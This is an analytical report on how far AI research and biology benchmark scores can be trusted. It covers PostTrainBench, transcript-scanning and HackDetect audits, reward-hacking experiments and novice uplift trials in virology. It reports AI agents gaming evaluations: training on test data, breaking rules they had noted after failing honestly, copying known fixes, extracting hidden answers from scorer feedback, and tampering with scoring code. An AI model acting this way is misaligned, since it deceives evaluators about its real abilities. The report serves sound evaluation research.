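Another option is to use tasks scored by people instead of a program. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's November 2026 update, which adds longer and more open-ended work. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score. According to Newsroom America, the researchers considered none of them useful. When people do the scoring, an agent has no scoring code to tamper with, though it can still produce work that looks better than it is. The result is also more relevant to the threat model, because choosing what to test is a part of research that automatic scorers rarely cover.

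### Permitted shortcuts on PostTrainBench

An agent can follow the rules of a research task and score highly without showing the ability the threat model requires. A newly trained language model, called a base model, can continue a text but is poor at following instructions. Developers turn it into a useful assistant through further training, called post-training. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar et al., 2026) tested whether agents can do post-training by themselves.

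Each agent gets one of four small base models, one of seven benchmarks to improve it on, internet access, and ten hours on a single high-end GPU. It receives no starter code or training data. The rules forbid training on the benchmark's test questions, changing the scoring program, and submitting or fine-tuning any model other than the one supplied. A language model checks the agent's code for violations. A run with a violation gets the score of the untrained base model, so cheating counts as having achieved nothing, as it does under METR's standard rule.

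Rank and colleagues report 23 flags for training on test material, across five agents. Claude Opus 4.6 had 12 of them in 84 runs and still came first overall. Eight of its 12 flags were on HumanEval, a programming benchmark on which it had only 12 runs. It averaged 24.7% there, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had no flags, reached 40.2%. A flagged run gets the base score however good the agent's other work was, so the penalty may well have hidden some honest ability.

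In other runs, the models cheated after their legitimate attempts had clearly failed. Kimi K2.5 submitted a ready-made assistant model after all its own training attempts had produced garbage. GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted early in one run that it wasn't allowed to generate training data with OpenAI's models, but did so about four and a half hours later, after several training attempts had failed. Counting such runs as failures seems about right.

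Scores achieved without cheating also need careful interpretation. Opus 4.6 raised the base models' weighted average score from 7.5% to 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the developers' own post-trained versions. But the base models reached 18.1% without any training when the prompt included a few worked examples. Rank and colleagues explain that base models often give a correct answer in the wrong format. They expect agents can reach around 30% fairly easily, just by teaching the models to follow instructions and format their answers.

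The results for individual benchmarks support this explanation. On function calling, where a model has to write a command to another program in an exact format, Opus 4.6's training raised the average score from 1.5% to 75.9%, while giving the base models worked examples raised it only to 1.7%. This benchmark accounts for all of Opus 4.6's overall lead of 5.1 points over the base models with examples. Averaged over the other six benchmarks with the same weights, the models Opus 4.6 trained scored slightly lower than the base models with examples, although penalties for cheating lowered its scores.

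### Learning from a stronger model

An obvious way for agents to score much higher is distillation, which means training the small model on a stronger model's outputs. People have published large collections of these outputs, often including the stronger model's reasoning. PostTrainBench's rules allow agents to use them if they don't overlap with the test. Rank and colleagues expected that approaching the official models' scores would probably require distillation, reinforcement learning (in which a model makes attempts and training favours those that score well) or entirely new methods.

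Whether distillation is permitted has little to do with the skill involved. GPT-5.1 Codex Max broke a rule by having an OpenAI model write training examples. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote its own health questions and answers to train a small Google model, in a run that Rank and colleagues don't describe as cheating. Both agents passed on knowledge from a model much stronger than the one they were training.

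The blogger shash42 argues in *What does your benchmark actually measure?* that distillation is a shortcut on PostTrainBench. The limit of ten hours on one processor is too short for much reinforcement learning, even on a small model, and two of the component benchmarks would also need a second model to judge attempts during training. The most promising strategy is therefore to find the newest strong model with published outputs and train on those. According to shash42, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2, the two best models on PostTrainBench when the essay appeared, did this in most of their runs. A company that already has the strongest model can't do the same, because there is no stronger model to copy.

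If this is right, even a score above 51.1% wouldn't show that an agent had discovered a better way to train models. The developers of the official versions could learn only from models that existed at the time, while agents can now use the outputs of newer ones. Scores could therefore rise from year to year without agents getting better at research, because people keep publishing better material to copy.

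Distillation still takes skill. Rank and colleagues show part of a run in which Opus 4.5 trained a small model for HumanEval. Opus 4.5 filtered out data that might overlap with the test, cut the amount of data after its first training run ran out of time, and fixed a problem with a missing file. After more than nine hours, the small model's score had risen from 0% to 37.3%. Frontier research also involves choosing data, managing limited time and fixing broken programs, so a good score is evidence that a model can do those parts of the work.

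A stronger objection to shash42's argument is that companies at the frontier also train models on model outputs. Developers can have a model try a mathematics problem many times, then train it on the attempts that reach the right answer. This requires a way to check answers but no stronger model. Some agents on PostTrainBench used a related method, reinforcement learning with a simple check for correct answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 added it in 33% of its tasks and Opus 4.6 in 3%, but Opus 4.6 scored higher, 23.2% against 16.4%. This shows that readers can't use the ranking to identify the agents whose methods would still work without a stronger model to learn from. It doesn't prove that reinforcement learning was the worse choice, because Opus 4.6 is the more capable model in general.

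The objection therefore narrows the argument but does not refute it. A high score is evidence that an agent can carry out a known kind of post-training on a small model with little help. It is weak evidence that the agent could improve the world's best model, where the hard part is finding training material or methods that nobody has yet. It also isn't evidence that the agent lacks this ability, because the limits on time and computing power discourage the methods that would reveal it.

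Distillation is the right thing to test for a different threat model, in which a group wants to turn a freely available base model into a capable assistant without the safeguards of commercial products. Such a group has many stronger models to distill from, and an agent that does this well gives the group an ability it may lack.

Newer systems make the scores even harder to interpret. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes several that raise PostTrainBench results by adding structure around the agent, including tools for searching and generating training data. *TrainExplorer* (2026) notes that one of them, AutoTrainess, has human training expertise built into its interfaces. A better result with such a system may reflect its designers' knowledge, so it is weaker evidence of what the underlying model could do alone.

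To separate distillation from other improvements, evaluators could run the same agents twice, once under the current rules and once with a ban on training data from models stronger than the one they are improving. The ban would have to cover examples the agent writes itself, since the agent is also a stronger model. Both runs would need enough computing power for reinforcement learning, or the agents might fail the second for lack of hardware. Any improvement in the second run beyond what worked examples in the prompt can achieve would be better evidence of the ability the threat model requires.

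Evaluators can also study research inside the companies, where agents already work on frontier models. According to Newsroom America, METR found in November 2026 that AI might be doubling the speed of AI progress at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines this research directly, so it doesn't depend on a small benchmark resembling frontier research. But outsiders can't check the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

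## Auditing many benchmarks at once

Each review described so far covered one benchmark or one evaluator's own tests, and the reviewers knew those tasks well. Evaluators rely on many more benchmarks than anyone has checked this closely. In July 2026, two teams published audits in which language models searched transcripts from many benchmarks for the same set of problems. One team mainly tested how reliable such searches are, and the other tried to measure how much shortcuts raise scores.

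### Four scanners and their test

Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, took their criteria from the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. They dropped those that a transcript can't settle, such as whether a benchmark includes a program that solves every task, and built scanners for four problems:

- Ground-truth access: the model can get information that gives away the answer. This includes solution contamination, training contamination and prompts that reveal too much.
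- Tool failure: a tool or outside service that the task requires doesn't work.
- Guessing: so few answers are plausible that a model could pass without doing the task.
- Ambiguous answer format: the instructions leave out something the scorer insists on, such as units or the number of decimal places.

Ground-truth access and guessing can produce passes that don't reflect ability, while tool failure and ambiguous formats can produce spurious failures.

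The team ran each scanner with two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Scanners and human graders scored transcripts on the same scale. A transcript gets 0 if it contains no evidence of the problem, 1 if the evidence is inconclusive, 2 if the problem is clear but doesn't seem to affect the result, and 3 if the problem changes whether the model passes. For example, if a model reads a leaked solution, the transcript gets a 2 when the model still fails and a 3 when it passes because of what it read. A score of 2 or 3 counts as a flag.

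Mohl and colleagues built the development set from transcripts of SWE-bench Verified, CORE-Bench (in which an agent reproduces the results of published papers from the original code) and three other benchmarks. Five people labelled the transcripts without seeing any scanner output, and the team revised the scanners' prompts to match the labels more closely. Clear violations were rare, so the team also created some by disabling tools, deleting format instructions or giving the model the solution. Models that had the solution often did the task themselves, and some failed. Their transcripts rarely showed that the answer had leaked, so scanners could seldom have detected it.

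The team then froze the prompts and ran the scanners on a test set. It contained other tasks from SWE-bench Verified and CORE-Bench, along with KernelBench, CVE-Bench and τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark. The graders produced 770 labels for the development set and 742 for the test set, each a judgment of one transcript for one problem.

A random sample of the test set would have contained few violations, so the team aimed to label 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts per benchmark, then weighted the results to represent the whole set. For example, if a scanner flags 50 of 550 transcripts and people read 25 from each group, each flagged transcript they read represents two and each unflagged one represents 20. If they find nine violations among the flagged transcripts and one among the unflagged, the scanner caught an estimated 18 of 38 violations, or 47%. Without the weighting, the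 estimate would be 90%.

### How often the scanners were right

AISI hasn't published how many cases its cheating monitor misses, but Mohl and colleagues report this for all their scanners. In the table, "either" means a flag from one of the two models was enough.

| Problem | Confirmed cases | Caught by GPT-5.4 | Caught by Sonnet 4.6 | Caught by either | Correct flags, either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
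| Ground-truth access | 62 | 70% | 42% | 75% | 37% |
| Ambiguous format | 20 | 25% | 45% | 61% | 30% |
| Guessing | 19 | 93% | 44% | 93% | 58% |
| Tool failure | 10 | 74% | 17% | 78% | 15% |

Combining the two models finds most cases but produces many false alarms. For tool failure, about six out of seven flags were wrong. The percentages are also rough, particularly for tool failure, where the 95% confidence interval for the combined scanner runs from 45% to 100%. Mohl and colleagues had wanted about 100 confirmed cases. If one transcript in ten has a problem, they would need to read about 1,000 randomly sampled transcripts to find that many.

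Accuracy also varied greatly between benchmarks. The samples for single benchmarks were small, and the team reports flag rates for them but no accuracy figures. On CVE-Bench, for example, the scanners flagged almost every transcript for ground-truth access, probably because the tasks require obtaining information that the target is supposed to protect. On τ²-bench, where a language model plays the customer, GPT-5.4 treated ordinary replies as leaks. When a customer mentioned which order contained a tablet, GPT-5.4 gave the transcript a 3, while Sonnet 4.6 and the human grader gave it a 0. On CORE-Bench, GPT-5.4 often reported missing software as a tool failure, although installing the software is part of the task.

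An auditor therefore can't assume that a scanner will do as well on a new benchmark as it did on average here. Someone who knows how the benchmark is meant to work has to check what it flags.

### Graders who had seen the scanner's verdict

Unlike the graders of the development set, the graders of the test set could see the scanners' output, which may have biased their labels towards agreement with the scanners. For example, a grader might accept a doubtful flag because the scanner's explanation sounds convincing. But the graders were willing to overrule the scanners, since they rejected most of the combined flags for three of the four problems.

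The bias may be more serious for unflagged transcripts. A grader who knows that a scanner found nothing has less reason to read a long log closely and may overlook a violation the scanner missed. Suppose a scanner catches 30 of 50 real violations, or 60%. If the graders overlook ten of the 20 it missed, those ten aren't counted, and the scanner appears to have caught 30 of 40, or 75%.

Seeing the scanners' output can also make reviewers' labels more accurate. Mohl and colleagues report that some violations would have been difficult or impossible for their reviewers to find without help. But reviewers get this help only on cases the scanners caught, so the scanners' detection rate looks higher than it would if the reviewers had found every violation.

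GPT-5.4 caught 53% of ground-truth cases in the development set and 70% in the test set. Scanners usually do worse on new material than on the material used to tune them, so the increase may be partly due to this bias. It could also be due to chance or to differences between the benchmarks. Sonnet 4.6's rate fell slightly, from 47% to 42%. The team could measure the bias by having other people label some of the same transcripts without seeing the scanner output.

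### Faults that people confirmed

Despite their errors, the scanners found real faults, the most serious of which were in CORE-Bench. In one task, GPT-5.4 was supposed to run three programs in turn and report the labels of two lines in the final plot. The labels were written in the plotting program, so GPT-5.4 read them there and never produced the plot. In other tasks the answer was a colour, an axis label or a common statistical result such as "<0.05", and models sometimes guessed it.

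CORE-Bench also rejects correct answers. Some tasks don't specify how many digits to report, and a model that answers "light blue" fails if the expected answer is "blue". The benchmark can therefore overstate one model's ability to reproduce research and understate another's, which matters if evaluators use it to judge how much AI research a model could do.

On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.6 copied the fix for a Django issue, including the comments, from the project's history. CAISI's earlier search of the benchmark found no passes achieved this way, but that search covered older models and only one attempt per task.

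A CVE-Bench case was harder to classify. Claude Opus 4.6 passed a task using a secret key that nothing in the transcript had revealed and that it had apparently memorized from public sources. Both scanners and the human grader gave the transcript a 1. An attacker could use the same public information, so the pass may be relevant to a threat model involving well-known software, but it is poor evidence that Opus 4.6 could attack an application it had never seen.

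### How many clean transcripts are enough

An auditor who reads a batch of transcripts and finds no problem would like to conclude that problems are rare. Mohl and colleagues calculated how large the batch has to be. Suppose 5% of transcripts contain a problem and the reviewer notices a share *s* of those cases. The chance of finding a problem in any one transcript is then 0.05*s*, and the chance of finding none in *n* transcripts is (1 − 0.05*s*)ⁿ. To rule out a 5% rate with 95% confidence, the auditor chooses *n* so that this chance is 5%:

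$$(1 - 0.05s)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - 0.05s)}$$

The auditor needs 74 transcripts if the reviewer catches 80% of cases, 119 if the reviewer catches 50%, and 59 if the reviewer catches all of them. Ruling out a lower violation rate takes more transcripts. Mohl and colleagues say that ruling out a rate of 2.5% takes 199 transcripts when the reviewer catches half the cases, but the formula gives 239 for 2.5% and 199 for 3%.

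They call a 50% detection rate a conservative assumption for scanners, but five of the eight model-problem combinations in their own test fell below it. At Sonnet 4.6's 17% detection rate on tool failure, an auditor would need 351 transcripts. When the two models were combined, their lowest detection rate was 61%, at which an auditor would need 97 transcripts.

The formula assumes that people check every flag, so that no false alarms remain, and that transcripts are independent and equally likely to contain a problem. In practice, attempts at the same task usually share its faults. Suppose 120 transcripts come from ten attempts at each of 12 tasks, and a faulty task shows its fault every time. If 5% of the benchmark's tasks are faulty, there is a 54% chance (0.95¹²) that none of the 12 is, in which case even a perfect reviewer would find nothing. Auditors can avoid this by reading one attempt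 at each of many tasks.

Detection may not be independent either. If a scanner always detects leaked files but never detects memorized answers, and the two are equally common, it catches 50% of cases on average. A clean batch of 120 transcripts would provide no evidence about memorized answers, and adding more transcripts would not change that.

A clean batch is also evidence only about the model that produced it, because a model that is more capable or more prone to cheating may find a loophole that this one did not exploit. Mohl and colleagues suggest adding agents that deliberately look for loopholes. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) describes a tool that does this, BenchJack, which tries to build a working exploit. A coding agent then repairs the flaw, and BenchJack tries again. On benchmarks with a good initial design, three rounds reduced the rate of successful exploits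 to nearly zero.

### From an exposed shortcut to a misleading score

Flagging a fault in a benchmark doesn't show how much the fault changed the score. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces HackDetect, an audit tool built to investigate this. It looks for a chain of three steps: the benchmark's protocol exposes a shortcut, the agent uses it, and the resulting score is misleading. The protocol includes the scoring and everything the agent can see or change during the task.

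AutoLab, a benchmark of research and engineering tasks, provides an example of the full chain. In one task, the agent must search for a sorting network (a fixed series of comparisons that puts any 16 inputs in order) that uses as few comparisons as possible. The task description identifies the best known network, which has 60 comparisons and is publicly documented. The agent received full marks for writing out the published network, and its transcript showed no search.

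In another AutoLab task, the expected results of a database operation were stored where the agent could read them. The agent ignored them and wrote a real program, so the chain stopped at the first step. An agent may also read a hidden file without using it in its submission, and the score then still reflects the agent's own work.

Shao and colleagues make an exception for faults in the scoring itself. In a WildClawBench task, the agent read a book chapter and stopped without writing the requested summary, yet the scorer gave the empty submission full marks. The score was misleading even though the agent hadn't exploited anything.

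HackDetect analyzes the saved records of a run. A program first selects passages that might matter, and it is designed to select too many. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then judges them one at a time, using the task description, the submitted work and the scorer's output. It must cite the evidence for each step, and HackDetect checks those citations against the records.

Shao and colleagues compared the judge with human labels on two benchmarks to validate it. The main check used 53 transcripts from Frontier Science, a set of scientific research questions from OpenAI. People found that the agent had copied from the source paper in 38 of them, and HackDetect caught 29 of these (76%). It also wrongly flagged two of the 12 transcripts in which the agent had worked out the answer itself. It flagged none of the other three, in which the agent had used no tools and apparently remembered the answer. Overall,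 29 of its 31 flags (94%) were correct.

On MLS-Bench, a machine-learning benchmark, it agreed with all 21 human labels. Some of those transcripts were deliberate tests for false alarms, in which an agent read a hidden file but didn't use it. The paper doesn't report how many of the 21 contained a real shortcut, so the result is better evidence about false alarms than about missed cases. Neither check covers the software benchmarks in the audit.

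### Rates from 15 benchmarks

Shao and colleagues audited 2,385 transcripts from 15 benchmarks. The five highest rates count different things:

| Benchmark | What the rate covers | Positive | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Science | Runs that passed | 331 of 494 | 67.0% |
| AutoLab | Tasks with an exposed shortcut, used or not | 24 of 36 | 66.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Transcripts preselected as suspicious | 23 of 106 | 21.7% |
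| SWE-bench Pro | Transcripts preselected as suspicious | 14 of 130 | 10.8% |
| FrontierSWE | Audited transcripts | 4 of 42 | 9.5% |

Frontier Science and AutoLab have almost the same rate, but only the Frontier Science rate reflects what agents did. GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 passed 494 of 960 attempts, and 331 of those passes were flagged (67% of passes, or 34% of all attempts). In most of the flagged passes, the agent found the paper behind the question and copied its solution. The two models had similar rates, 65.0% and 69.7% of passes, which suggests that the main problem was access to the papers. The real rate may be higher, because the labelled sample of 53 transcripts had 38 cases of copying but only 31 flags. The same ratio would raise 67% to about 82%, though the sample is too small for a firm correction.

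The AutoLab figure is the share of tasks that have a weakness. Agents solved some of those tasks honestly, including the database task, so the figure doesn't mean that two-thirds of AutoLab's scores are false.

The figures for SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro aren't estimates of how common shortcuts are on those benchmarks, because Shao and colleagues had already picked out suspicious transcripts. The same is true of three other sets in the audit. Five sets contained no positive transcripts: MLS-Bench and four from Tencent's internal benchmarks. Several of the authors work at Tencent, so a check by outsiders would make those results more convincing.

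Other audits use different definitions. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) counts a violation only if the transcript shows how the agent got around the task, that this affected the grade and, normally, that the agent did it knowingly. It puts other undeserved passes in a separate category. *OWE-Bench* (2026) counts exploit attempts, including failed ones, but only if the agent's commands make the purpose clear. It doesn't require evidence from the agent's stated reasoning, because models differ widely in how much reasoning they reveal. An empty submission that gets full marks would be positive for HackDetect but wouldn't count as an exploit attempt in *OWE-Bench*. A higher rate in one audit therefore doesn't mean that its benchmarks are worse.

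### The gap G

To express how much a shortcut raised a score, Shao and colleagues subtract the score without the shortcut from the score with it:

$$G = S_{\text{exploit}} - S_{\text{intended}}$$

One of their examples comes from *EdgeBench* (2026), a benchmark of day-long tasks built by ByteDance's Seed team. An agent had to predict how a fluid flows around a cylinder. After each submission, the scorer reported the size of the error for every hidden case. Over more than 400 submissions, the agent used these errors to work out the hidden answers, then submitted a table of them and scored 1.000. The best submission based on a model of the physics scored 0.165, so:

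$$G = 1.000 - 0.165 = 0.835$$

Nearly all of the perfect score came from the feedback. Shao and colleagues report five such gaps, ranging from 0.447 to 1.00:

| Case | With shortcut | Without | G | Where the lower score comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildClawBench, chapter summary | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | The same empty submission after a validity check |
| *EdgeBench*, program synthesis | 0.980 | 0.121 | 0.859 | The best honest submission observed |
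| *EdgeBench*, fluid flow | 1.000 | 0.165 | 0.835 | The best honest submission observed |
| MLS-Bench, cause and effect | 0.639 | 0.018 | 0.621 | A result without help from the order of the variables |
| Frontier Science | 0.850 | 0.403 | 0.447 | Runs whose answers didn't closely match the source paper |

These gaps don't measure average inflation. Shao and colleagues calculated G only where they had a lower score to compare, and three of the five cases aren't part of the 2,385 transcripts. Two of the three are faults that the developers of *EdgeBench* found while building the benchmark. The developers present them as diagnostics, not model results, and revised or removed the affected tasks. Shao and colleagues constructed the third case, from MLS-Bench, to test whether their categories covered a subtle shortcut. They found no positive transcripts among the 139 they audited from ordinary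 MLS-Bench runs.

How much a shortcut inflates a benchmark's average score also depends on how many runs it affects. *EdgeBench* has 134 tasks, so if the fluid-flow task had stayed in the benchmark with its loophole and every task were scored from 0 to 1, a gap of 0.835 on that task would have raised the overall average by only about 0.006. The mean of the five gaps is 0.75, but subtracting that from a benchmark's score would assume that every run had used one of these shortcuts.

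The lower scores are also not equally reliable. The WildClawBench comparison is sound, because only the scoring changed. In the *EdgeBench* cases, nobody reran the agent with the loophole closed. An agent that spent all its submissions on honest work might have scored higher or lower than the best honest score observed, so the real gap could be smaller or larger.

Shao and colleagues describe the Frontier Science gap of 0.447 as the effect of removing access to the answers. But it equals the difference between the average for runs that closely matched the source paper (0.850) and the average for the rest (0.403). If they calculated the gap this way, it could reflect more than copying. Questions whose papers are easy to find might also be easier to answer, and agents that search persistently might do better in other ways too.

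### Removing the shortcut and running the task again

Rerunning a task with the shortcut removed shows how often a model could have passed honestly. It also gives a better estimate of G, because the two versions differ only in the shortcut. If a model passes nine of ten attempts with the shortcut and four of ten without it, G is 0.5, with a standard error of about 0.18. That is enough to show that the shortcut mattered, but not to estimate its effect precisely.

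*RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) shows how this works when a task has two shortcuts. Agents had to improve small machine-learning models and could raise the reported score either by changing the scoring code or by training on the test data. The researchers ran tests with both routes open, with each one closed separately, and with both closed. Scripted attacks always succeeded through an open route and never through a closed one.

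The experiment also included ordinary agents that had no instructions to cheat. When the scoring code was unprotected, these agents tampered with it in half of their runs. Blocking access to the test data did not change this rate, but protecting the scoring code reduced successful cheating to zero, so the false results came from tampering with the scoring code. The experiment covered only three tasks and two fairly weak models, so the 50% rate provides little evidence about current models. The runs were also split evenly between two agent designs, so one design may have tampered every time and the other never.

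It is harder to be sure that the shortcut is gone on a larger benchmark. Luo and colleagues first make the smallest change that blocks it, then replay the recorded exploit to confirm that it no longer works and check that the reference solution still passes. In their case studies, the same protected information was still available by another route, so they also had agents attempt the repaired task afresh and judged every new pass by the original standard. After the final repairs, no attempt reached the protected information and every pass was legitimate. If a repaired task has no legitimate passes, they don't consider it ready for use, because a failure could mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the repair broke the task.

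Developers sometimes close a loophole before they run any tests. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Poolside, describes removing leaked project histories from the affected benchmarks before scoring the company's models. A language-model judge and a manual review then found no significant cheating. These steps make the scores easier to trust, but without results from the unrepaired benchmarks, nobody can calculate how much the leak would have raised them.

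Rerunning a whole benchmark gives the average inflation directly. When Dan and colleagues blocked GitHub on SWE-bench Pro, one model went from passing to failing on 16% of the tasks. If it gained no new passes, its overall score had been 16 percentage points too high. On one of those tasks, the same model's G could be as high as 1.

Luo and colleagues provide a less direct comparison between two models. They audited 3,810 passing runs, including runs by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, on the unrepaired SWE-bench Pro. They confirmed violations by Fable 5 on 36 of 49 tasks it had passed. Fable 5.1 passed 24 of those 36 tasks, at least 20 of them without a confirmed violation. If the two models have similar abilities, Fable 5 could probably have solved more than half of the 36 without a violation. But the test conditions weren't identical, and Fable 5.1 may be better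 at programming. Running Fable 5 again on the same 36 tasks with the shortcuts removed would show how many it can solve without them.

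## Biology: from multiple-choice questions to novices in a laboratory

Repairing a benchmark makes its score a better measure of the ability its designers had in mind. In biology, that ability may still be very different from the one the threat model requires. A model can attack a computer by itself, but someone has to work in a laboratory to make a dangerous virus. One common threat model therefore depends on the capability claim that a model helps people with little training do hazardous biological work. Evaluators have tested this claim with multiple-choice questions, questions about failed experiments, written plans and, in 2025, eight weeks of laboratory work.

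### Choosing an answer without seeing the question

In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) published a test of knowledge that could help someone misuse science. Its biology part, WMDP-Bio, has 1,273 four-option questions. Experts wrote them to cover facts that are harmless in themselves but closely related to biological weapons.

An options-only test checks whether a model needs the question by hiding it and asking the model to choose from the four possible answers. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time, so a much higher score means that the options contain clues to the answer. Length is one clue. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, perhaps because question writers qualify the correct answer more carefully than the wrong ones.

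Language researchers had already used this idea. In 2018, Poliak and colleagues and Gururangan and colleagues separately studied tests in which a program reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first. They hid the first sentence, and programs still did much better than chance, partly because the people who wrote the second sentences had favoured certain words. Researchers call tests with the first sentence hidden hypothesis-only tests, which are a type of partial-input test. In 2024, Balepur and colleagues ran an options-only test, in which language models saw only the answer options, and the models also beat chance.

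In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about dangerous biology from their models' training data and needed to know whether the models lacked that knowledge. They tested WMDP-Bio by giving three other models only the answer options, without the questions. Those models scored 54.7%, 51.4% and 50.1%. One of the three had a reported training cutoff before WMDP's release, so it probably hadn't memorized the answers.

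All three models chose the correct option on 405 questions, or 31.8% of the test. If their correct choices had been independent, all three would have been right on only about 14%, so they were evidently responding to the same clues. O'Brien and colleagues removed those 405 questions and kept the other 868 as a more robust version of the test. They then compared a model trained on unfiltered data with two trained on filtered data.

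| Training data | All 1,273 questions | 405 removed questions | 868 kept questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |

The unfiltered model's score falls from 52.8% to 43.2% on the robust version. Random guessing would score 25%, so about a third of the model's lead over chance disappears.

Still, not all 405 questions are shortcuts. One is about what a certain enzyme does in flu viruses, and only one option describes the enzyme correctly. A model can use knowledge of biology to choose that option without seeing the question. The table suggests that such cases are common. The strong filter lowered scores by 24 points on the removed questions and by less than 9 on the kept ones. If models could answer the removed questions without biology, taking biology out of their training should have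 made little difference. The filter might also have removed practice with multiple-choice questions, but when O'Brien and colleagues gave one filtered model extra practice, its score rose by only about two points.

The options-only test can also miss shortcuts. A question stays in the robust version if any of the three models gets it wrong. If the options alone gave each model an 80% chance of choosing correctly, the question would still stay about half the time (1 − 0.8³ = 49%).

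In another format, the model sees the question with one answer at a time, so it can't compare the options, and the evaluator records the probability the model assigns to each answer. This works for 1,076 of the questions, and on these the filtered models did no better than chance. That is better evidence that they lack the knowledge than a low multiple-choice score. But a high score from an unfiltered model would show only that it knows some relevant facts, not that it could work out why a novice's experiment failed.

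### Questions about experiments that went wrong

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from the biosecurity group SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, tests that kind of help. According to the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), the VCT covers practical troubleshooting of virology experiments, and a companion test covers work with human pathogens that biosecurity experts consider high-priority.

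VCT is also harder to pass by elimination. Each question lists several statements, and the model has to mark every correct one and no others. Four statements allow 16 possible combinations, and ten allow 1,024. Telltale wording could still help a model judge individual statements, so an options-only test would be worth running here too.

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virology experts on questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could look things up, but they couldn't ask colleagues or use language models. The result therefore compares o3 with experts working alone under a time limit, whereas experts in a real laboratory could ask colleagues.

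VCT leaves out much of what a novice has to do. The question writer has already noticed that something went wrong, picked out the relevant details and described them in technical language. A novice may not notice the problem until days later, or may describe it too vaguely for any model to diagnose. The test also excludes explicitly hazardous material. Even a good answer is only advice, which someone still has to carry out.

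VCT has 279 questions, 172 of which need an image. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a score for only the other 107 and warns readers not to treat it as a result for the whole test. Two VCT scores may therefore measure different things, and a text-only score is weak evidence of whether a model can help someone who sends a photograph of a failed experiment.

Other evaluators have tried to make their tests closer to what a novice sees. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) describes questions that combine text and images, as a novice might when asking for help. A model beat the expert score on these questions for the first time in mid-2025. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces a benchmark of 100 tasks that use raw experimental data. OpenAI thinks older benchmarks may miss the ambiguity of everyday work because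 they use charts and images selected for scientific papers.

### Novices answering questions and writing plans

None of these tests includes a novice, but human uplift trials do. They compare the performance of people who have a model with that of similar people who don't, and the difference is called uplift. Such trials are an outside check on benchmark scores, much as the maintainers' reviews were for SWE-bench. If a high score means that a model can help people, those who have the model should do better.

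AISI ran a study in which people without relevant expertise wrote a protocol (step-by-step instructions) for recovering a virus. Those with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol compared with those who had only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so this doesn't mean that 4.7 times as many people succeeded. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, 54% of the model group would have, which is 2.7 times the rate. AISI doesn't report the percentages.

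*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on questions from eight biology benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest task. Using models multiplied their odds of a correct answer by 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87), raising accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. On VCT, novices averaged 27.7% with models and 5.1% without, while experts without models averaged 22.2%. Only ten people answered the VCT and other short questions, alternating between working with and without models, so the results depend heavily on a few individuals.

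A more basic weakness of the study as an outside check on benchmarks is that its outcome is itself a benchmark score, which a novice can raise by copying the model's answer. About 80% of participants with access to models asked them directly for answers to key questions. On most of the benchmarks, models working alone scored higher than novices using them, so novices often didn't get the full benefit of the models' abilities. The study is good evidence that novices can get expert-level answers from a model, but it doesn't test whether they could use those answers.

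Participants could also take some of the same shortcuts as the models. A few found questions from two of the benchmarks posted in full online. Zhang and colleagues stopped collecting data early on one of these benchmarks and asked participants not to look at the answers on the other. Models helped on every benchmark except a long virology task. This may be because the researchers had given all participants the key scientific paper, and models are good at finding the right paper.

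### 153 novices in a laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested novices in a laboratory. Active Site, which ran the trial, describes it in a summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, as the largest and longest in-person randomized trial of AI in biology.

The team recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the safety classifiers that companies use to block hazardous requests. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before the assignment, then up to 39 four-hour sessions in the laboratory between June and August 2025.

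Participants worked on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They got a goal for each task but no instructions, chose their own materials and could try as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from. The main measure, or primary endpoint, was completion of the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The team registered this measure in advance, which prevented it from choosing a more flattering one later.

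Four people with models reached the endpoint (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%), so two more successes would have put the model group ahead. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. If the true rate without models is 6.6%, the rate with them could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 17%.
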